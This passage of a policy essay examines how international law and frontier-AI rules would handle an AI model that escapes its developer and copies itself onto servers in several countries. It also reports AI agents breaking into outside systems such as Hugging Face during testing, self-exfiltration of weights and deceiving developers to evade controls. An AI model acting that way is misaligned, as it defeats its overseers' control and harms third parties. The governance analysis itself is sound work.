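The Court held that a state breaches its own duty when it fails to regulate private companies' emissions with due diligence. This answered some states' argument that they could not be responsible for those emissions, because the breach does not depend on attributing the companies' conduct to the state. The Court also held that the duty applies to global environmental problems, rejecting other states' argument that it covered only direct harm from one country to another. Although many states contribute to climate change, an injured state can bring a claim against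 any state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage, without involving the others.

The Court also held that the duty applies before any harm occurs. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more care a state has to take. States may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore "plausible indications of potential risks", and they have to seek the information they need to judge a risk. States with greater capabilities must do more, which for AI would put the heaviest demands on the United States and China.

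Non-binding documents can affect what counts as reasonable care. The Court said that current standards may come from recommended technical norms and practices as well as from treaties. It also treated the reports of the UN's climate science panel as authoritative statements of the best available science. If judges treated the UN's AI panel in the same way, its non-binding reports could raise the standard of care for every government. The G7's voluntary code of conduct could have a similar effect.

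On this reasoning, Brazil could argue that the United States was already in breach before the model escaped, because it had let the company train and release the model without adequate rules, testing or plans to warn other countries. Brazil would not have to show that the United States controlled the company, or prove damage, which the Court requires for compensation but not for responsibility.

A few months before the Court gave its opinion, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reached a stronger conclusion by a different route in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible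 harm. In their view, extinction would be so bad that governments cannot wait until scientists know how likely it is, though they do not claim that it is likely.

Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still dispute the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. The Court used the principle more cautiously, as a guide, "where applicable", to what due diligence requires. The opinion therefore supports Druzin and colleagues on acting under uncertainty but does not settle whether precaution creates a duty by itself. The right to life also has a practical weakness. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects this right, and the United States has long maintained that the treaty does not protect people outside its territory.

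The climate opinion also has limits when applied to AI. The Court was asked about the environment and framed its answers accordingly. It set a stringent standard of care for the climate because the risk was "indisputably established", whereas experts still disagree about the risk of loss of control. Any state may object to a breach of the climate duties because all states share an interest in the atmosphere, but judges might or might not extend that reasoning to human control over AI. Advisory opinions are also not binding, although governments and courts usually take them seriously.

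Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. The Netherlands and Japan, among others, say it is. In national statements that the UN published in 2021, the United States said it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty, and Britain expressed similar doubts about a specific rule for cyberspace. The US position is awkward because the United States brought both the *Alabama* and the Trail Smelter claims. It also matters a great deal because many of the companies at issue are based there.

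Even a state that accepts the duty may not know what it requires. In climate policy, the Court could draw on the Paris Agreement and on decades of decisions by the parties to it and to earlier treaties. For loss of control, one government could call voluntary testing reasonable care while another insisted on licences, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them. Timing is also a problem, because under the Commission's articles on responsibility a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. Until then, Brazil would have to rely on the separate duties to regulate, assess risks and notify others.

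### Who pays

The 1972 Space Liability Convention avoids most of these arguments. A state that launches an object into space, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim doesn't have to prove that the state was careless or could have foreseen the crash, and the state is liable even if a private company launched the rocket. If the countries cannot settle a claim within a year, either can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

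In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

No treaty of this kind exists for AI. Brazil would have to prove that the United States breached a duty and that there was a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage. A claim can fail on the second requirement even after a serious breach. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no financial compensation because nobody had shown that fulfilling this duty would have averted the genocide. The United States could likewise argue that better rules might not have stopped the escape.

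In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles on sharing the losses from hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should ensure that victims get prompt compensation, normally from the operator and without proof of fault. But the principles are not binding, and they have the same scope as the Commission's prevention articles, so the dispute about physical consequences would come up again.

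Absolute liability would be difficult to transfer to AI. In 1972 few countries launched anything into space, and they could expect the damage to be rare and local. A rocket also has an identifiable launch site, whereas an AI company may be based in one country, train its model in a second and rent servers in a third. If the developer's home country had to pay, the United States would accept most of the world's liability. A catastrophe might also cost more than any country could pay. Still, the prospect of a large bill would give the home government a reason to act beforehand, because it adds a cost to doing nothing in the volunteer's dilemma.

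### Weapons, war and force

Under the main weapons treaties, whether an item is banned depends on why someone makes or keeps it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar exception for peaceful uses of toxic chemicals. A general-purpose AI model has many peaceful uses, and its developer did not build it as a weapon. If such a model escaped human control and tricked a laboratory into producing a dangerous pathogen, the Biological Weapons Convention would require the government there to stop the work. That duty would cover the pathogen but not the model's other copies.

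The laws of war apply only during armed conflict, either between states or in prolonged fighting that involves organised armed groups. Escaped software is neither a state nor a group of people under command, so these laws would not apply in the scenario however many people died. How they apply to AI can be unclear even in wartime. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the experts behind the main manual on cyber warfare disagreed about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it is an "attack". It is also unsettled whether an operation started by an AI system counts as an attack if no human selected the target.

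The UN Charter's ban on the use of force binds states in their relations with one another. The Charter article containing the ban does not mention causation, but according to the International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the ban presupposes a connection between a state's conduct and the harm. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, then whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A state that allowed a company to train a model might meet the first test, but it would be hard to call that a use of force against another state.

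These rules could matter if a government misunderstood what was happening. In the first hours, Indian officials might see only that servers in Germany were attacking their electricity grid with American software. If they concluded that a foreign state was behind the attack, they might claim a right of self-defence. The law on the use of force would limit how they could respond, but it does not require the United States to tell them that an escaped system was responsible.

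### Accidents and disasters

Accident law is a better fit because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. A country has to give notice at once if an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country. It must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected, which it can reach directly or through the agency. Each party names an official contact point that the agency can reach at any time.

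The treaty covers only radioactive material, but most of its terms would suit an escaped AI system. It covers accidents at private companies, applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't require fault, and everyone knows in advance whom to call.

An AI version of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident would be harder to enforce. Under the convention, the country where an accident happens has to judge whether it is serious enough to report, and there is no penalty for failing to report it. But neighbours with the right detectors can discover an accident from its radioactive fallout, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. If an American company lost control of a model that copied itself onto Indian servers, India would have no comparable way to find out until the copies did something noticeable.

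Disaster policy has a broad scope but little binding force. UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction in 2015, and it runs until 2030. It covers disasters from natural and man-made hazards, including technological ones, so an AI failure that cut off electricity and hospitals could easily fall within it. It encourages governments to understand their risks, prepare for disasters and expand early warning systems. But it is voluntary, so a government that ignored AI would not breach any obligation under it.

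In 2016 the International Law Commission completed draft articles on protecting people in disasters, which define a disaster by its effects, such as widespread deaths or large-scale damage. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided that states should conclude a treaty on the subject by the end of 2027. The draft would oblige states to reduce the risk of disasters and cooperate in responding to them. It would probably apply to the hospitals in the scenario, but the duty to cooperate would begin only once the disaster occurs, which may be too late to contain the system.

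### The Security Council

Only the UN Security Council could order all three countries to shut down the copies. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace and may then impose measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council need not find that anyone has broken the law, so Article 39 can cover dangers that the other categories miss.

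The Security Council's powers would suit a response to escaped AI systems. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows it to call for cutting off economic relations and means of communication, so it could tell governments to disconnect particular servers. It can also impose general duties. After the September 2001 attacks, it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, and in 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. In principle, it could require every government to report escaped AI systems.

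The closest precedent for a threat with no hostile actor is Ebola. In Resolution 2177, adopted on 18 September 2014, the UN Security Council called the extent of the outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution. It urged countries to send staff and supplies and to lift restrictions that isolated the affected region, but did not require them to. By then, about six months after health authorities had confirmed the outbreak, more than 2,000 people had died. A response that slow would be useless against an AI system that copies itself within hours.

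At a September 2025 Security Council debate on AI, Yoshua Bengio listed loss of human control among the risks relevant to the Council's work, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The US representative rejected "centralized control in global governance of AI" and called a fixation on existential risks a danger to progress. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a wider split before the meeting. Some members wanted the Council to keep up with technology so that it could prevent threats, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

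A permanent member can veto a measure even when its own conduct is at issue. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain in some votes on peaceful settlement, but not in votes on binding measures. In the scenario, the United States might well support shutting down stray copies, since they would threaten Americans too, but it would be less likely to accept a measure that covered its own companies' data centres. Disputes can delay action even without a veto. The United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization in a resolution on COVID-19, and the Council did not adopt its first resolution on the pandemic until July 2020, more than three months after the WHO had declared it.

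If the Council failed to act, an injured country might act alone and plead necessity. Under the Commission's articles on responsibility, necessity can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, as long as it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker wrecked in international waters, to burn its oil before more reached the coast, and no state protested. Brazil might use the same argument if it broke into servers in Germany to delete the copies there. The argument would fail if Brazil could have had them deleted by asking the German authorities, and necessity could not justify bombing a data centre.

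### A rule without a trigger

International law probably contains a rule for loss of control, the duty of due diligence. The case for applying it is strong enough that a government would take a legal risk if it knew of an escaped AI system on its territory and ignored it. Whether the duty applies to AI, and how strictly, remains open, but states could clarify this without a treaty. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The climate opinion came a little over two years after the request.

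However, an advisory opinion could not establish which event obliges a government to warn others about an AI system. General international law does not specify this, nor how quickly the government must give the warning or whom it must notify. The 1986 nuclear convention covers these points for nuclear accidents because governments negotiated them. Judges are unlikely to supply precise deadlines and thresholds, since the ICJ said in its climate opinion that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the leading AI states may want new agreements on agents that act beyond their principals' control. Alternatively, middle powers could require agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets.

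International law also has no body that must apply it in time. The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force, so a case against either would need its consent or a treaty that sends the dispute to the Court. The Security Council can act quickly, but it does not have to investigate a warning or explain why it ignored one. Even if Brazil had a good legal claim against the United States, nobody would be obliged to help it while the copies were running.

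## What the rules written for frontier AI cover

Some of the rules written for frontier AI specify which events require a warning about an AI system, how soon it must be given, and to whom, which general international law does not. These rules apply mostly to companies. The table shows whether each main text obliges anyone to prevent, report or respond to loss of control.

| Text | Whom it binds | Prevent | Report | Respond |
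|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Assess and mitigate the risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Companies that sign it | Evaluate loss of control specifically | Within 2 to 15 days | Each company puts one of its managers in charge |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of frontier models | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Large developers follow their own framework |
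| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Assess and reduce risks to human rights | States report periodically on how they apply it | Nothing specific |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Nobody | Recommendations | Recommendations | Recommendations |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Nobody | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nobody in law | Companies promise to stop if the risk is too high | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

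### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to test their models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

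Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention loss of control. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public safety or to society as a whole, and its preamble lists unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. A provider that ignored this danger would therefore take a serious legal risk.

The details are in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, but they may choose other ways to do so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign. Signatories must always analyse four risks, including loss of control.

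Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. The Code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as such a breach, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report incidents (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

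This specifies what must be reported, by when and to whom, which general international law does not. The five-day deadline is still long for software that can copy itself within hours.

The Code also deals with diffused responsibility inside a company. Each signatory must make specific executives responsible for managing systemic risks and responding to serious incidents. Someone else, who must not run the research or product business, has to monitor their work. This comes close to giving the risk a designated owner, but only for one company's models.

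The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

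The EU insists that the threat of huge fines or bans makes the law strong enough (Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it would probably struggle to investigate several large developers at once.

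The threshold for reporting has already caused problems. Under the Act, as opposed to the Code, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that stops a model's escape in time could argue that it had no serious incident to report.

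OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May 2026 and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv notes that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

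A company's report to the AI Office may not reach the countries in danger. The company also sends it to authorities in EU member states where appropriate, but the Act makes the information confidential, and the Commission may share it with regulators outside the EU only if they have an arrangement to protect it. The Act does not oblige the Commission to warn non-EU countries such as India or Brazil about an escaped model.

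A recall would not help those countries much, because it would only stop the provider from supplying the model in Europe. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply only to their providers, so it could not use them to make a cloud company in Brazil shut down a server.

### Models that a company uses only internally

AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. The AI Act's coverage is least certain for testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act, according to Constantin's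 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One of its questions is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was still questioning the companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, regards it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use more broadly. The Act covers a provider that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", which could include a company that gives staff in its European offices access to an unreleased system. The Commission's guidelines also give some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market. However, the Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research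 and development, and arguably also exempts research and testing before internal use begins. A company that uses a model to help design the next one could say that this is scientific research, although many safety researchers are particularly worried about this use.

The exemption matters less if the model is already on sale. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat later versions by the same provider as part of one lifecycle, which begins with the main training run. So a company that lost control of a test version of a model it already sold might have breached its duties for the product. The gap is widest for models a company never sells. The period before release can also be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could.

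California's SB 53 is more explicit. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, so developers must assess loss of control too.

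Other texts treat unreleased models differently. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The Council of Europe convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would presumably cover a test that shut down a hospital. As written, the convention deals with dangerous testing better than the AI Act does.

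Huxiu's commentary attributes the EU's problem to the Act's design, which treats a model as a finished product that a company puts on the market. Some American states are starting to regulate earlier in a model's development. SB 53 counts the computing power used to retrain a model as well as to train it, and an Illinois act lists development among the activities it regulates. But the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

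### California's reporting rule

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies of that size. But unlike voluntary schemes, the law makes a company's own commitments legally binding. The company still writes those commitments and may change them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

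Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

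The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not require it to tell anyone abroad. Brazil might learn of an incident from the office's anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027, but it would more likely learn of it earlier from the press.

### A treaty, a framework and two sets of pledges

Of these texts, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a treaty that would bind states themselves. Its parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. The convention does not name loss of control, but a system that killed people would clearly affect human rights.

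The convention's exemptions exclude much of the activity relevant to catastrophic risk. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security interests. For private companies not acting on a government's behalf, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other measures. Nearly all frontier developers are private, so a government could ratify the convention and regulate them only lightly.

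No court enforces the Council of Europe's AI convention. Parties report to a conference of all the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. They should exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, but the convention sets no deadline and provides no emergency contact point. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it did not have these a year after it opened for signature. The United States has signed the convention, which does not oblige it to carry out the terms, and China has not signed it.

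Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It updates its classification of risks and recommends technical and governance measures, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The 2025 version already included preventing loss of control among its principles.

China's framework is advice, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. But the Chinese government has considerable informal power over its companies, so the framework may matter more in practice than its legal status suggests. Other Chinese rules could apply if an escaped model attacked Chinese networks. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, far faster than the EU or California requires for AI. Neither the framework nor the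 reporting rule requires China to warn other countries.

The G7 code of conduct asks developers to identify and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including the risk that models copy themselves. On reporting, it asks them only to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". No one can penalise a company for sending the OECD a poor report or none.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Zhipu AI from China, made a more demanding promise. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The promise covers development, so it applies to models used only internally. Its signatories include companies that no Western regulator could easily control. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether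 it has crossed them, and the text has no procedure for responding after a model escapes.

### What each company plans and what nobody plans

The companies' frameworks contain the most detailed plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models against capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before the company proceeds. Pistillo describes thresholds for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google's highest such threshold is for a model that could fully replace any of the company's teams working on AI capabilities. Mengesha credits the frameworks with firmly committing to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards and naming who decides.

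Unless a law such as SB 53 applies, only the company enforces its framework, and the company can change it. Competition is an obvious reason to do so. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. He approves of stating such a condition openly, but this one loosens a commitment and does not improve the response to a failure.

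Mengesha's larger complaint is that every company plans for its own model. If OpenAI's model copied itself onto Google's cloud servers, OpenAI's framework might specify when to stop the model, but neither company's framework would cover how the two should act together. The people in charge would first discuss this during the emergency, or act without knowing what the others would decide.

He thinks companies have good commercial reasons for leaving this out. A company that prepares for a joint response pays for standby staff and planning, while everyone shares the benefit. If it says in advance exactly what it will do, it also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He cites experiments based on climate policy, in which players had to pool enough money to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.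 AI companies have a similar problem because nobody knows how much caution will prevent a loss of control.

His remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model escaping. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing.

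This proposal is a sensible way to find out whether everyone expects somebody else to make the first call, and it would cost far less than a new regulator. Nobody has tried it, though, and Mengesha's diagnosis rests mainly on his reading of three companies' policies. Firms could file vague plans, especially if the rewards were small. The registry also needs a public authority to run it, and no international body has that task. A national authority would leave out companies and cloud providers abroad unless they volunteered.

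The incidents of 2026 have led the companies to cooperate more closely. Euractiv reported in September that the heads of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to strengthen their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination on better standards. Better standards might make escapes rarer, but they do not replace a plan that assigns responsibilities for responding to one.

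### Where the obligations stop

Obligations are strongest for a company that sells a very capable model in the EU, and mostly concern assessing that model and reporting its failures. They weaken if the company never releases the model, except in California, and weaken again if nobody has been hurt, except for signatories of the EU's Code. They nearly vanish when the danger moves outside the EU.

Detection, the first step of the oversight chain, depends almost entirely on the developer. None of these texts requires cloud providers to look for escaped AI systems. Developers must notify regulators in some places, but regulators have no firm duty to notify each other across continents. The texts contain almost nothing on the later steps. The Commission can decide and act for the EU market, but no text makes anyone responsible for ordering or carrying out a shutdown in several countries.

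The rules only partly cover the last step, answering for the result. The EU and California can fine a company for breaking their rules, whether or not its model harmed anyone, but those fines would not compensate victims abroad. Lawsuits over the 2026 incidents may show whether ordinary courts can do more.

Governments' own preparations have the same weak points. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions. The most evident gaps were in sharing incident reports, responding to emergencies, and exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. The report excludes military AI, about which even less is public.

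The AI Office should receive a report within five days if the American company whose model copied itself onto servers in Germany, India and Brazil has signed the EU's Code and the Act applies to that model. The company may not have to report to California until someone is hurt. The owner of the servers in India might notify the Indian government under India's cybersecurity rules, but none of the texts in the table would require the developer, the American government or the European Commission to tell India or Brazil.

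## What gap analyses have measured

In a gap analysis, researchers list the risks they care about and the institutions or rules that might deal with them, then score how well each institution or rule covers each risk. Empty cells in the resulting grid suggest gaps. Most of the grids researchers have drawn up since 2019 show thin preparation for cross-border emergencies. Coverage of loss of control varies, ranking near the top in one grid and near the bottom in another.

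### Where each step can mislead

A gap analysis can only find gaps among the risks it lists, and a risk that takes up five rows has five times the weight of a risk with one. The choice of institutions matters just as much, because a sample with many company policies will make the problems that companies work on look well covered.

Most scales used in gap analyses run from no mention of a risk to detailed rules about it. Scorers have to decide whether a sentence in a preamble counts as coverage, and a vague requirement can get the same score as a precise one.

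A low average score for a risk can reflect a sensible division of labour among instruments. Suppose 21 instruments each get a score from 0 to 3 for the same risk. If all 21 merely mention it, the average is 1. If one strong law deals with it fully and the other 20 ignore it, the average is 0.14, although people are probably much safer in that case. The highest score for each risk is therefore usually more useful than the average for finding coverage gaps, provided that the instrument with that score applies to the companies and countries that matter.

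### Eight hazards and two drivers

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, republished a map they drew in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation. They counted a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today). Their eight hazards were AI, asteroid impacts, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions and unknown risks. They added two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse, because similar conditions had contributed to the fall of earlier civilisations.

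For each hazard they mapped the relevant treaties and international organisations, along with expert networks, companies and campaign groups. They then described what these covered and missed and what needed attention, and graded the gaps in a closing chart. Plenty of law covered climate change and nuclear war, but there was often no good way to enforce it. Solar geoengineering, catastrophic uses of AI, inequality and some kinds of pollution were largely or completely neglected. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or to look out for new ones.

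Under AI, they looked at cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons and "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. They called the development of such AI "ungoverned" and the most neglected part of international AI law. Companies and researchers had partly filled the gap, but a 2017 survey of 45 projects trying to build such systems had found only 15 actively working on safety. Bodies such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had some connection with AI but no direct mandate over it.

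"Ungoverned" is no longer accurate, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now apply to the companies developing the most capable models. But the map's comparison of volcanoes and asteroids doesn't depend on AI and is still useful. Super-volcanic eruptions happen roughly once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once in several hundred thousand, yet governments had done more about asteroids. One likely reason is that people can deflect an asteroid but cannot stop a volcano. Governments seem to focus on the risks they can do something about, which aren't always the most dangerous ones.

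Climate change was among the best-covered hazards, but its treaties dealt with expected warming and had no mechanism for responding rapidly if the climate approached a tipping point. A risk can therefore count as covered even when the rules address only its ordinary form. Sundaram and Mani also find it unclear whether the existing rules on biosecurity and nuclear war account for a global catastrophe.

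Rhodes and Kemp were cautious about ranking the gaps. In their recommendations, which appear in full in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they call for more work on whether gaps can be compared across different risks, and on what basis. Most later exercises have scored gaps without resolving this question.

### The countries outside the room

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which looked mainly for gaps between institutions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

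To measure representation, the advisory body checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe treaty, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. No initiative had been joined by 118 states, including 48 of 54 in Africa and 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific. Every state in the Western group had joined at least one.

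The figure of 118 countries depends heavily on which initiatives the advisory body sampled. It left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, all of which had support from nearly every country. Counting any one of them would bring the number close to zero. The omission is reasonable if the question is which countries write the rules in small groups, but the figure does not mean that 118 countries have no part in AI governance.

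Only nine of the 118 missing countries were among the top 60 AI nations, according to a draft presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Few of the 118 could supervise a frontier developer even if they were included. But an escaped AI system could still run or do harm in them, so a warning is probably the most important thing they are missing.

On coordination, the advisory body listed 27 documents from the UN and related organisations that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding. It found another 29 that deal specifically with AI, none of them binding. Many UN agencies work on AI, but none has a comprehensive mandate for it. Their contacts in national governments are also specialised. UNESCO, for example, deals with ministries of education, science and culture, and the ITU with telecommunications ministries. Neither agency would obviously be responsible for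 handling a warning about an escaped AI model.

The implementation gap is largely a lack of follow-up and money. The advisory body estimated that helping poorer countries build their AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, and found no existing global fund of the right size and purpose. Closing this gap would spread AI's benefits, though it would do little directly to stop a dangerous system.

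The General Assembly has since acted on some of the advice, creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the advisory body recommended. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It gave every country a place in the discussion, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still concentrated in the United States and China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that 29 countries also signed an agreement in Shanghai that July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, so a repeat of the 2024 count would need to cover at least one more initiative.

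### Twenty-one instruments and 29 risks

In 2026 one researcher scored 21 prominent AI governance instruments against 29 subcategories of risk. The instruments included the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of individual companies. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention a risk and 1 if it only acknowledged the risk, for example in a preamble. It scored 2 if it set specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed them up.

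The average over all 609 cells was 0.64. The researcher also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gave 168 larger cells. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, accounted for nearly all the enforcement.

| Category of risk | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
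| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| People and society | 0.35 |
| Economy | 0.30 |

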